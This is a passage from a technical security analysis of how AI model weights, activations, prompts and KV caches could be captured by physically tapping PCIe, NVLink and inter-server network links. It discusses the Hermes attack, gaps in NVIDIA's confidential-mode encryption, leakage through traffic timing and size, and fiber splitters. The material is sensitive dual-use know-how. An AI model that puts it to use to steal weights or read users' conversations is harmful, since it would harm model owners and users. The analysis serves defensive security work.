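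Other data crosses the link for as long as the model is running. The CPU sends the GPU commands and kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of the calculation. Prompts go to the GPU as lists of token numbers, and answers come back the same way. At four bytes per token, a 10,000-token prompt takes up 40 KB, one five-millionth the size of a 200 GB model. An analyser that could filter out everything else could therefore record prompts and answers for a very long time.

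The GPU may also move data out of HBM when space runs short. Language models store intermediate results for each conversation to avoid reprocessing the earlier text for every new token. Some servers move these results to system memory when a conversation pauses and bring them back when it resumes. If an operator keeps some weights in system memory, those weights cross PCIe every time the GPU needs them, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to reload.

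The weights may cross other PCIe links on their way from a drive or network card to the CPU. Gu and colleagues note that confidential virtual machines usually protect this traffic with ordinary disk and network encryption. That encryption can't protect the weights between the CPU and the GPU unless the GPU can decrypt them.

### The Hermes attack

*Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) showed that a PCIe tap can yield a complete working copy of a neural network. The attack targets machines that companies sell with a private model inside, since the customer can open them. The CPU and GPU might both be well protected, but the traffic between them was unencrypted.

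The team tested three consumer graphics cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti, each on its own over PCIe 3.0. Their analyser, a Teledyne LeCroy Summit T3-16, had 8 GB of memory, half for each direction of traffic.

Interpreting the recording took more work than capturing it. When a small network for recognising handwritten digits processed a single image on the GT 730, the analyser recorded 1,077,756 packets, of which only about 20,000 were useful. The packets also arrived out of order. The team matched each reply to its request using a tag that both carry, then sorted the replies by the order of the requests.

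They next had to find the commands that move data and the commands that launch kernels. NVIDIA doesn't publish the format of either, so the team sent known data to a GPU and looked for the resulting patterns in the traffic. They also ran known models to learn which kernels belong to which type of layer. They could then identify an unknown model's layers by looking up the kernels they saw.

Each launch command contains the memory addresses that the kernel reads and writes. If one layer writes to an address and another reads from it, the second layer must take its input from the first. Zhu and colleagues used this to work out how the layers connect. They found the weights by tracing each layer's addresses back to the transfer that delivered the data. For the largest blocks, the transfer command didn't include the size, so they calculated it from the layer's dimensions. For example, a layer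 with 3 × 3 filters, 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 = 2,359,296 weights.

The attack reconstructed all three test networks on all three cards, taking 5 to 17 minutes each time. On 10,000 test images, the copies had the same accuracy as the originals: 98.25% for the digit network, 93.59% for VGG16 and 91.45% for ResNet-20.

No other published attack seems to have recovered a whole model from a physical tap on an accelerator's wires. The recovered networks were tiny by current standards. The largest, VGG16, had 15 million parameters, or 60 MB at four bytes each. A larger version of about 500 MB slightly overflowed the analyser's 4 GB of memory for incoming traffic, because the analyser also recorded a lot of other data. Some of that was start-up traffic, which wouldn't grow in proportion to the model, but an analyser still needs much more memory than the weights alone would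 take up.

Zhu and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, using an analyser with more memory or capturing a large model in parts by starting the recording later each time. Current analysers have up to 36 times as much memory as theirs, but a 200 GB language model is over 3,000 times the size of their largest network. Splitting the model over eight GPUs would reduce each link's share to about 400 times the size of that network.

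An attacker would also have to repeat the reverse engineering for newer GPUs and software. Language models might be easier to reconstruct in one respect, since they usually repeat the same kind of block dozens of times and so have fewer types of layer to identify. An attacker who already knew the architecture could skip much of the work that Zhu and colleagues did.

### When confidential mode is off

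Zhu and colleagues thought encryption would be hard to add because ordinary GPUs of the time had no hardware for it. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have had that hardware since Hopper, but they encrypt PCIe traffic only in confidential mode. When this mode is off, an eavesdropper can read the weights, kernels, commands, prompts and answers.

Administrators can read the GPU's memory over PCIe when confidential mode is off, including weights that are already in HBM. Gu and colleagues report that in confidential mode the GPU blocks these reads and hides most of its control registers. When they scanned an H100's registers in this mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of the registers do.

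Probably only a small minority of GPUs run in confidential mode, though there seem to be no public figures. The mode requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and software that runs in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA (2025) lists further restrictions in the August 2025 release notes for its confidential computing software. Blackwell customers could use only one GPU per virtual machine, which ruled out the largest models. Confidential mode was also incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards access GPU memory directly and is important for training across many servers.

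NVIDIA has since lifted the first restriction. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes confidential computing with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, including encryption on NVLink. Performance is also no longer a strong reason to leave confidential mode off. In NVIDIA's tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an HGX B300, the mode reduced output tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%.

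When confidential mode is off, an intruder with a PCIe analyser could read everything on the link. A company that runs its own models in its own building may leave it off because it sees little point in a feature designed to protect customers from the operator.

### Encryption through bounce buffers

On Hopper GPUs, encrypted data passes through a shared buffer in system memory, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer.

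1. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, it and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret. From this they derive 44 keys, according to Gu and colleagues. Incoming and outgoing data have different keys, as do the GPU's various copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of its memory.

2. The CPU encrypts the data inside the virtual machine's private memory. It uses AES-GCM, a form of the AES cipher that also produces a tag for detecting changes.

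3. The CPU copies the encrypted data to the bounce buffer. The GPU can read this buffer, but so can the server's operator.

4. A copy engine fetches the data over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the data into a protected part of the GPU's memory.

Results return to the CPU the same way, with the GPU encrypting and the CPU decrypting.

AES-GCM uses the key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, K, and combines it with the data, P, to get the ciphertext C = P ⊕ K, where ⊕ flips the bits of P where K has a 1. The counter must never repeat under the same key. If it did, two messages would use the same K, and combining their ciphertexts would cancel it out, leaving C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. Anyone who knew one message could then read the other. According to NVIDIA's notes, an H100 stops transferring data when its counter runs out, which prevents a repeat.

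NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with physical access could collect ciphertext and try to decrypt it or recover the key. Changing keys regularly would limit how much ciphertext the attacker could collect under any one key, but in August 2025 Blackwell and Hopper's eight-GPU mode couldn't change keys without restarting the virtual machine.

A rough calculation suggests this is a minor problem. After encrypting n blocks of 16 bytes, an attacker's advantage in telling the ciphertext from random noise is at most about n²/2¹²⁹, assuming AES itself is sound. A year of nonstop traffic at 64 GB/s under one key would be 1.3 × 10¹⁷ blocks, which limits the advantage to about one in 43,000. Even an attacker who could tell the ciphertext from noise wouldn't learn the key or the weights from that.

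Stealing the keys is more plausible than breaking the cipher. The CPU does the encryption in software, so the keys must be in the virtual machine's memory, where an attack such as DDRop might reach them. But an attacker who could read that memory could often take the weights directly, and one who could forge attestation through the host's memory might get the customer to send the weights.

### IDE and TDISP

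Bounce buffers require extra copying, and software has to choose what to encrypt. Two additions to the PCIe standard are meant to avoid both problems. IDE, short for Integrity and Data Encryption, encrypts traffic in the PCIe hardware. TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, lets a confidential virtual machine trust a device such as a GPU.

The host first authenticates the GPU and sets up IDE keys with it. TDISP then locks the GPU's configuration so that the host can't change it unnoticed. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation and accepts the GPU if the check passes. From then on, the GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer.

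The GPU and CPU both have to support these standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that any PCIe switch between them must also support IDE to pass on the encrypted traffic. Servers with eight GPUs often have such switches.

NVIDIA designed Blackwell to support IDE and TDISP, but software support has come more slowly. In August 2025, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 still used bounce buffers, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell also used them with a later driver, version 590.

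Linux, which runs on most AI servers, gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026 (Kernel Newbies, *Linux 6.19*, 2026). *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) lists link encryption as the first of four phases, followed by accepting devices through TDISP, giving them secure access to memory, and checking their attestation. Kardashevskiy's code covered the second phase for AMD processors. In March 2026, *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed code for the first phase on Intel processors.

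NVIDIA's tests on the HGX B300 used an Intel server with Linux 6.17, so they almost certainly relied on bounce buffers too. Buying a Blackwell GPU doesn't guarantee that IDE is active. Whether it is active makes little difference to someone trying to read the weights, since bounce buffers also encrypt them, but it affects how much else an eavesdropper can see.

NVIDIA's release notes also state that, in confidential mode, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its GDDR7 memory chips. A tap on those chips would therefore capture ciphertext, although the notes don't specify whether the encryption is deterministic. There is thus no need to assume, as a precaution, that the card's memory is readable in this mode.

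### What encryption leaves visible

Gu and colleagues found that an H100 in confidential mode encrypted the contents of the driver's commands but not the information needed to manage them. The driver places commands in a queue in shared memory, and the GPU places its replies in another. The researchers could read the queues' headers, the addresses of their entries and the pointers to the next command. Long commands take up several entries, and the researchers could often identify a command's type from the number of entries alone.

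An attacker who can write to this memory could also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that this might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although a command with altered contents would fail the authenticity check.

Gu and colleagues also found that the driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory but doesn't encrypt them, so an observer can see what the GPU is erasing. The signals that report completion have no protection. The researchers couldn't fully check the commands that run the model because NVIDIA's closed software handles them.

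These observations came from inspecting the server's memory and software, not from tapping the wires. But the GPU fetches the queues over PCIe, so an analyser should see the same unencrypted fields. Someone with only a tap would have to find those fields among millions of other packets.

Encryption also doesn't hide the size of a transfer. Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GPU's control processor, and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. An eavesdropper on PCIe can count the bytes with an analyser, so they wouldn't need this timing difference.

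Loading a model probably reveals the most. If each of eight links carries 50 GB during start-up, the model takes up about 400 GB, or 400 billion weights at one byte each. If the software copies each weight matrix separately, the size of each copy narrows down the layer's dimensions. A 32 MiB transfer, for example, could be a 4,096 by 4,096 or a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix of two-byte weights. Software that combines many matrices into one transfer would hide these sizes.

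While the model is running, PCIe traffic shows when the server is busy and roughly how much text it processes. NVIDIA mentions that serving software copies the new tokens back to the CPU after each step, so an observer could count the steps and measure the time between them. With only one user, this would give the approximate length of each answer. On a busy server, the GPU processes many users' requests together, so they are hard to separate. The transfer sizes reveal little about the words, because every token ID takes up the same space.

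IDE would close some of these gaps by encrypting the contents of every protected packet, including the queue pointers. But it normally leaves packet headers, which include addresses and lengths, readable because switches need them to deliver the packets. The standard has an option to encrypt part of the header. Gu and colleagues recommend making transfers take a constant time or adding random delays, which would help against an attacker who only measures timing. Hiding a model's size from someone monitoring the link would also require dummy traffic, which would use some of the link's bandwidth.

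## What can be read from NVLink

While a model is running, its GPUs exchange much more data with each other than with the CPU. Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives a Blackwell GPU's NVLink bandwidth as 1.8 TB/s, seven times that of its PCIe connection. Like PCIe, NVLink runs outside the package, but its wires are several times as fast. During training, NVLink can carry weights as well as intermediate results. There seems to be no published case of anyone tapping it.

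### Where the wires run

| Design | Route of the wires | Easiest place to reach them |
|---|---|---|
| HGX server with eight GPUs | From the connector under each GPU module, across the baseboard, to two or four switch chips | The module's connector |
| NVL72 rack | From a tray's circuit board, through a connector and copper wiring at the back, to a switch tray | The connector behind the tray |
| Plug-in cards such as the H200 NVL | Across a removable bridge between neighbouring cards | The bridge |
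| NVLink-C2C, between CPU and GPU | Across a short stretch of circuit board between soldered packages | The board itself |

On an HGX baseboard, high-speed wires usually run inside the board and reach the surface only at connectors and chips. Removing a GPU module exposes one end of its NVLink wires, so a probing interposer could in principle fit under the module.

The wires are easier to reach in a rack. A Blackwell NVL72 has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, and nine switch trays. ServeTheHome describes a cartridge of cables that connects the trays. Each GPU has 18 links, and each link has two pairs of wires in each direction, so the cartridge needs 72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 pairs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) describes the newer trays as having no internal cables, with "blind-mate" connectors that line up by themselves as the tray slides in.

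A technician can therefore reach these connectors without a soldering iron. Fitting an interposer between them would be harder, because it would hold the tray away from the back of the rack, where the tray also has to connect to its power supply. An attacker might do better to replace the whole cartridge with one that has built-in taps, but would have to get one made.

NVLink-C2C has no connector. According to Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, it uses many slow, simple wires, with the sender's clock signal travelling alongside the data. Both features would make the signals easier to record, but an attacker would need many fine probes on a crowded, liquid-cooled board. The attacker would learn more than from other NVLink wires, because weights stored in the CPU's memory cross this link on their way to the GPU. Aubrey notes that software can treat the CPU's and GPU's memory as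 a single pool, so users' conversations can cross it too.

### What GPUs send each other

Software can split a large model over several GPUs in different ways, which determine what crosses NVLink.

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs. Suppose one block of a model computes y = f(xA)B, where x is the list of numbers that represents a token, A and B are weight matrices, and f is a simple nonlinear function. GPU i holds some columns of A, called Aᵢ, and the matching rows of B, called Bᵢ. It computes f(xAᵢ)Bᵢ, and the GPUs then add their partial results over NVLink to get y, an operation called an all-reduce. The weights stay on their GPUs, and the link carries only activations, the numbers that the model computes from its input.

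Someone with a copy of the model could recover the text from recorded activations by running candidate words through the model's first layers and checking which ones produce the same values. Anyone can download a copy if the model's weights are public.

Working out secret weights is harder. If a block were a single matrix with 8,192 inputs, an attacker could calculate every weight from complete recordings of its input and output for 8,192 suitably varied tokens. The nonlinear function between A and B rules out this calculation. An attacker could still train a substitute for each block on its recorded inputs and outputs, which should be easier than imitating the whole model from its final answers. Nobody seems to have tried this with recordings from a physical link.

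Other ways of splitting a model send less data or different data. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so activations pass between GPUs only where one run ends and the next begins. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, uses eight of its 384 experts at a time, according to StorageReview. NVLink then carries each token's activations to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and the results back.

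*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much NVLink traffic varies. It measured how much confidential mode slowed down two models. NVLink encryption slows a model more when more data crosses the link. For MiniMax-M2.7, which used tensor parallelism for part of each layer, the slowdown grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5-397B, which used none, it shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that avoiding tensor parallelism gives an eavesdropper fewer activations to record.

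During training, the weights themselves can cross NVLink. In ordinary data parallelism, each GPU has a full copy of the model, works on different examples, and shares its gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. An attacker with the starting weights and every gradient could recompute the finished model, but missing a single step would introduce errors. Sharded training saves memory by storing only part of the weights on each GPU. The GPUs must collect the rest from each other for every layer at every step, so a complete recording of one late step would contain a nearly finished model.

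### One link out of 18

If a Blackwell GPU spreads its traffic evenly across its 18 links, a tap on one link captures 5.6% of it. Tapping both directions of that link captures 1.4% of all traffic between the GPUs in an eight-GPU server, and 0.15% in a 72-GPU rack. The share is smaller on Vera Rubin. Aubrey describes 36 switch chips that connect every GPU to every other in a single hop, so each GPU needs a connection to each chip, and a tap on one connection would capture at most 2.8% of that GPU's traffic.

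A tap on one link would also capture only short pieces of the data. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink on the older V100 GPU, where three links joined each pair of GPUs they tested. Transfers of up to 256 bytes used one link, and larger ones spread over the others in 256-byte packets, though not always in the same pattern. If Blackwell works similarly, one token's activations, with 8,192 two-byte values, would fill 64 packets. The tap would capture three or four of these, or about 400 to 500 values.

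Activations change with every token, unlike the weights in HBM, so recordings made one link at a time can't simply be combined. An attacker would have to send the model the same prompt each time they moved the tap, and the recordings would match only if the GPUs repeated the calculation exactly. Exact repetition is less likely when the batch includes other users' requests.

Combining recordings from different links is more promising late in a sharded training run, because the weights change only slightly from step to step and pieces recorded at different steps would roughly fit together. Each GPU in a group of eight collects seven-eighths of the model from the others over 18 links, so one link would carry about 5% of the weights per step. An attacker would still have to tap all 18 links in turn without interrupting a training run that engineers are watching closely.

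Storage is less of a problem than for HBM. A model with 80 layers that does two all-reduces per layer, each on 16 KB of activations per token, has to all-reduce 2.6 MB per token. With a common method of adding results across eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times this amount, or about 0.26 MB on each of its 18 links. At 1,000 tokens a second, an instrument with 64 GB of memory could record one direction of one link for about four minutes if it skipped the idle time between bursts.

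### Three obstacles, according to NVIDIA

NVIDIA's first confidential mode for eight GPUs, Protected PCIe, leaves the NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs unencrypted. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise this traffic. NVIDIA replied "That is correct" and listed three practical difficulties for an attacker. It also described the mode as an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security" that it made to meet customer demand.

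**Getting an analyser.** NVLink is proprietary, and analysers for it seem to be harder to obtain than those for PCIe, as assumed in the reply. The big test-equipment makers don't appear to sell one, although NVIDIA presumably has its own tools.

The secrecy of NVLink's protocol is a weaker barrier than the lack of equipment. NVIDIA published the packet format for the first generation of NVLink but not for the second, so Zhang and colleagues copied blocks of different sizes between two GPUs and watched the built-in traffic counters. They found that second-generation packets carry up to 256 bytes of data, in steps of 32 bytes, just as in the first generation. Zhu and colleagues used a similar method in their PCIe attack. An attacker who buys or rents the same model of server can run such tests on NVLink, and needs to do so only once per generation.

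But Zhu and colleagues started with packets that a commercial analyser had already decoded. An NVLink attacker would first have to turn voltages into packets. Fast links typically scramble their data to keep the signal balanced, add error-correcting codes, and split the stream over several wires. These steps are not encryption, and a well-funded team could probably reverse them, but doing so would be a substantial engineering project. *NVBleed* gives only limited evidence that it would succeed, because counters measure how much data arrived, not how the bits looked on the wire.

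More companies are also learning the confidential NVLink protocol, because NVIDIA lets other firms build the link into their own processors through NVLink Fusion. These firms need technical documents and ways to test their chips, so more engineers will know the protocol and more laboratories will have tools for it. Confidentiality agreements may keep this knowledge and these tools off the open market, but they are weak protection against a government or a dishonest employee.

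AMD's Helios rack relies on open standards such as Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), according to VentureBeat. Because UALink is published, nobody needs to reverse-engineer it, and test companies have a market for analysers, as happened with PCIe. Outsiders can also check how any encryption works, which they can't easily do with NVLink. Publishing the standard doesn't make the wires slower or easier to reach. But because the protocol is public, a UALink system's security against a tap will depend on whether the operator turns on encryption.

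The second difficulty is that an attacker would "probably" have to alter the circuit board to insert a monitor. This fits the machines in question, because Protected PCIe runs only on eight-GPU HGX systems. An interposer under a GPU module might avoid cutting into the board. It would be more practical in these air-cooled servers, where each module has its own heat sink, than in a liquid-cooled machine. But it would still have to pass hundreds of fast signals without damaging them, and no such product seems to be on sale. The argument is much weaker for racks, because NVLink already leaves the board through connectors.

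**Disturbing the signal.** The reply's last point, and the most convincing of the three, is that a probe may slow the link or corrupt data, and that the user may notice. A Blackwell link sends 200 Gb/s over each pair of wires using four voltage levels, so each symbol lasts only 10 picoseconds. With the simple one-picofarad probe considered for PCIe, each voltage change would take about as long as five symbols. To keep that to a tenth of a symbol, a probe could add only about 0.02 picofarads, less than an ordinary solder pad adds. On Hopper, where the traffic is unencrypted, symbols last twice as long, which helps the attacker but doesn't make crude probes workable.

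The copper can tolerate little extra signal loss. Doubleword reports that an Ethernet standard in development aims for one metre of copper cable at this speed, although the chip company Marvell has managed 2.5 metres. An attacker could restore the signal with a retimer, a chip that reads the incoming bits and sends them out again. Lee and colleagues used a repeater in a similar way, at much lower speed, to copy memory commands. A retimer for NVLink would have to take part in the link's start-up procedure, so the attacker would need to understand that part of the protocol.

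NVLink may be even harder to read on Vera Rubin. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 3*, a pseudonymous analysis from valley.town, attributes the doubling of NVLink's speed to signalling in both directions at once. If so, the voltage in the middle of a wire is the sum of two signals. Each chip can subtract its own signal, but an eavesdropper would have to separate the two in some other way.

It is less certain whether anyone would notice a disturbance. Vera Rubin's switches report detailed information about each link, according to Aubrey. But NVIDIA also designed its racks to tolerate faults, and according to its driver release notes, GPUs keep working at reduced bandwidth if one switch tray fails or is removed. A clumsy tap might therefore look like a bad connector. If the operator is the attacker, the customer may notice only that the model is slightly slower.

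### Encryption by generation

| System | NVLink traffic in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| HGX H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Unencrypted with eight GPUs |
| HGX B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Encrypted, with up to eight GPUs |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell with Grace CPUs) | Probably no confidential mode for the rack |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted across the rack, according to NVIDIA |

According to NVIDIA's announcement of Protected PCIe, attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. That would help against someone who loaded altered firmware onto a switch. A passive tap changes no firmware or settings, so the attestation would still pass.

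Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits to encrypt NVLink traffic, but software support came later. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. NVIDIA promised support in a later release, and the user later confirmed that eight B200s were working with the 590 driver.

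Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured how much confidential mode's encryption slows B200s. It reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. During inference with well-chosen settings, MiniMax-M2.7 produced only about 1.5% fewer tokens on four GPUs and about 3% fewer on eight. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, entirely because of communication between GPUs. Operators therefore have a stronger reason to leave confidential mode off during training than during inference, and training is also when NVLink is most likely to carry weights.

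These measurements were made on the assumption that NVIDIA's security works. The slowdown is good evidence that the hardware does extra work on NVLink traffic, but it doesn't show that every field is encrypted, and nobody seems to have checked this with a probe.

NVLink is most vulnerable in Blackwell racks, where its wires run through connectors and cables that are easier to reach than wires on a baseboard. The GPUs contain the encryption circuits, but Aubrey lists confidential computing as not available on the racks' Grace CPUs. NVIDIA's overview of confidential computing on Blackwell includes the HGX B200 and B300 and the RTX PRO 6000, but not the GB200 or GB300. Unless NVIDIA offers link encryption separately, a successful tap on one of these racks would probably yield readable activations and, in some training runs, weights.

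It is unclear how encryption on Vera Rubin works with addition in the NVLink switches. The switches can do part of an all-reduce by adding up numbers as they pass through, which Aubrey says can halve the traffic. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode on B200s blocks multicast, a related function in which the switch sends one message to many GPUs. A switch can't usefully add encrypted numbers, so if Vera Rubin allows these additions while encryption is on, the switches must decrypt the data, and the wires would be safe only as long as the switches were trustworthy too.

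### What encrypted traffic still shows

As on PCIe, encryption leaves the timing and volume of the traffic visible. In the model with 80 layers, an eavesdropper could see 160 bursts for every token. If only one user were active, the eavesdropper could also tell from the size of each burst that a token's activations occupy 16 KB. Together, these figures suggest the number of layers and their width. Tapping a single link would be enough, as with a single memory channel. Serving many users at once would obscure the size, but not the number of bursts.

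Zhang and colleagues showed that such patterns can identify a program. They used traffic counters on P100 GPUs to tell which of 18 applications, including neural networks and scientific simulations, was running on a neighbouring GPU, with about 97.8% accuracy. On Google's cloud, they could also recognise which 3D character another customer's virtual machine was drawing, with a score above 88%, although the two machines did not communicate.

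These attacks ran in software on old GPUs, and confidential mode now blocks the counters that made them easy. Blocking the counters wouldn't stop a physical tap, which would measure the same volumes directly. But recognising one program out of 18 known ones is much easier than working out the design of an unfamiliar language model.

### What "every bus" includes

VentureBeat writes that Vera Rubin "encrypts every bus". StorageReview uses almost the same phrase but adds "in transit", which suggests it means data moving between chips. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* refers to data "across high-speed interconnects". In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), NVIDIA's Dion Harris promises "data security across CPU, GPU and the NVLink domain" but does not mention HBM.

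NVIDIA describes the protection more carefully than the press reports do. On its confidential computing page, it describes a security domain that includes the 72 GPUs, the 36 CPUs and their interconnects, and says this "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". That protection need not be encryption. Registers are inside the processor, which has to compute on readable numbers, so NVIDIA must protect them by controlling access. It could be protecting the memory in the same way.

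Asad and Grunseid contradict Gu and colleagues by writing that confidential mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, even on Blackwell. Their claim is weak evidence because they state it as background and did not test it, while Gu and colleagues examined the protection in detail, though on an H100.

"Every bus" most likely means NVLink, NVLink-C2C and PCIe, and data in Rubin's HBM probably remains readable. How well the CPU's removable LPDDR modules are protected is a more pressing question. Aubrey says Vera supports confidential computing, but does not specify how it encrypts this memory or whether an attacker could replay old data.

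## What can be read from network links between servers

Network cables between servers are the easiest wires to reach in an AI cluster. They run outside the machines, through cable trays and patch panels, and end in modules that a technician can pull out by hand. Network engineers also tap these links as part of their work, and Siemon's *Optical Network Tapping* lists troubleshooting, security analysis and performance monitoring among the reasons.

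In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered where inspectors could tap an AI cluster to check compliance with a treaty. They call taps on HBM or NVLink "very difficult". They expect fewer obstacles at network cards, InfiniBand connections and switches, which are more modular, follow more open specifications and carry around 100 GB/s instead of terabytes a second. Unlike these inspectors, an eavesdropper would lack the operator's cooperation, but the technical advantages of tapping the network would be the same.

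### Splitters, cables and switches

Links longer than a few metres usually use glass fibre. A passive splitter, which needs no power, sends part of the light to its destination and the rest to a second receiver. Companies sell splitters for links of up to 400 Gb/s. Telnet Networks' *Flex Tap Passive Fiber Optical Taps* describes a frame that holds 36 splitters in one rack slot. Standard transceivers and network cards can turn the diverted light back into packets, so the attacker doesn't need a special analyser.

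The main limit is the amount of light. Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB), as −10 log₁₀(f), where f is the fraction of light that gets through, so losing half the light is a loss of 3 dB. A splitter that divides the light evenly loses up to 4.0 dB on each side, according to Precision OT's *Test Access Point Datasheet 5.0*. One that sends 70% of the light to the network loses up to 2.4 dB on that side and 6.4 dB on the monitor side.

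The fibre maker Corning considers an even split acceptable for most Ethernet links, but advises engineers to check how much loss each link can tolerate. DR4, a common type of 400 Gb/s transceiver, allows about 3 dB between the two ends. An even splitter alone could exceed that, whereas a 70/30 splitter would leave at least 0.6 dB for the fibre and connectors. The attacker's receiver would then get less light than the standard requires receivers to handle, and might need an amplifier. DR4 also uses four fibres in each direction, so recording one direction takes four splitters.

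| Link | Typical use | How a tap could work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable | Within a rack | A device between cable and port reads and re-sends the signal | Very short symbols |
| Fibre with plug-in modules | Between racks | Passive splitter | Limited light |
| Fibre with optics in the switch package | Newest switches | Passive splitter outside the switch | Limited light |

Copper cables are harder to tap than fibre. In a recent 400 Gb/s cable, each pair of wires carries 100 Gb/s using four voltage levels, so a symbol lasts about 19 picoseconds. A simple probe would blur these symbols, as it would on NVLink. But any Ethernet switch can receive and resend packets, so an attacker could insert one into the link without building special hardware.

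Some new switches convert electricity to light inside the switch chip's package, so that end of the link needs no plug-in module. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's version is in production, with CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first customers. This design shortens the electrical wires that an attacker might probe and prevents anyone from swapping in a doctored module at the switch. A splitter on the fibre leaving the switch would still work much as before.

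An attacker may be able to capture network traffic without touching a cable. Many switches can mirror a port, copying all its packets to another port for monitoring. Someone with the switch's administrator password could turn this on remotely, and someone with access to the operator's monitoring equipment could use the taps already in place.

### What crosses the network

Servers in AI clusters exchange most of their data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) lists gradients, activations, weights, training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) among the data moved this way.

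The weights are most exposed on their way from storage to the servers. On PCIe, Zhu and colleagues had to work out which transfers held which layer, but a weights file often begins with a list of the matrices' names and dimensions. An attacker who captures an entire unencrypted file could therefore have a usable model almost immediately. A custom file format would make this harder but is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

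Training sends gradients between servers, and sharded training also sends weights. If the software shards a model across all the servers, each server's cables carry almost the whole model at every step. At full speed, a 1 TB model takes 2.5 seconds to arrive over eight 400 Gb/s links, with each link carrying 125 GB. Large training runs often also divide the layers among groups of servers, so one server's cables carry only its group's layers.

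When a model answers users, one machine may process the prompt and another write the answer. The first machine then has to send the second its stored results for the prompt, known as the KV cache. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each, the cache takes up 80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A 10,000-token prompt therefore produces 3.3 GB, which crosses a 400 Gb/s link in 66 milliseconds.

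The KV cache can reveal the prompt. In the first layer of many models, half of the cached numbers depend only on the token, not on its position or the surrounding text. The same token therefore produces practically the same numbers each time, as in a simple substitution cipher. An attacker who can send their own prompts to the model could in principle build a dictionary matching these numbers to tokens and use it to read other people's prompts.

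Users' prompts and the model's answers also cross the network inside the data center as ordinary text. On the internet, they are protected by TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a common design in which this encryption ends at a gateway inside the data center, which passes the decrypted traffic to the servers. The paper proposes putting taps there so that an auditor can check what enters and leaves a cluster. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but passive splitters are central to its design.

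How much a tap reveals depends on which network it is on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that well-connected groups of chips running separate copies of a model need to exchange little more than tokens with the outside. A tap between such groups would reveal conversations but almost nothing about the weights, except when the operator loads a model.

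### A terabyte in 20 seconds

A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB a second in each direction. At full speed, 1 TB of weights passes in 20 seconds, and recording one direction for an hour would produce 180 TB. Baker and colleagues conclude that on faster links, each tap would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds.

An attacker who wants the weights needs a short recording made at the right moment. The whole model would fit in the 2 TB of memory in a DGX B300, or on a few fast solid-state drives working in parallel. An hour of recording would take 180 times as much storage as the weights, and most of it would be useless.

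An attacker has a chance to record the model file each time a server loads it. An operator who installs a new model on 1,000 servers may send the same file 1,000 times, so the attacker can fill any gaps in a recording from a later load.

In practice the transfer may take longer than 20 seconds, because storage systems often can't supply data that fast. A server may also spread the load over several network cards. A tap on a server's own cable catches everything that passes through that port, but between switches the network divides traffic over many parallel links, so a tap on one of 32 equally busy links would catch about 3% of it.

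Text takes up so little space that long recordings are practical. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token of a streamed answer carries about 200 bytes of overhead, and assume that a GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, answers from a rack of 72 GPUs would total about 29 MB a second, and a 1 TB drive could hold more than nine hours of output.

### Encryption on Ethernet and InfiniBand

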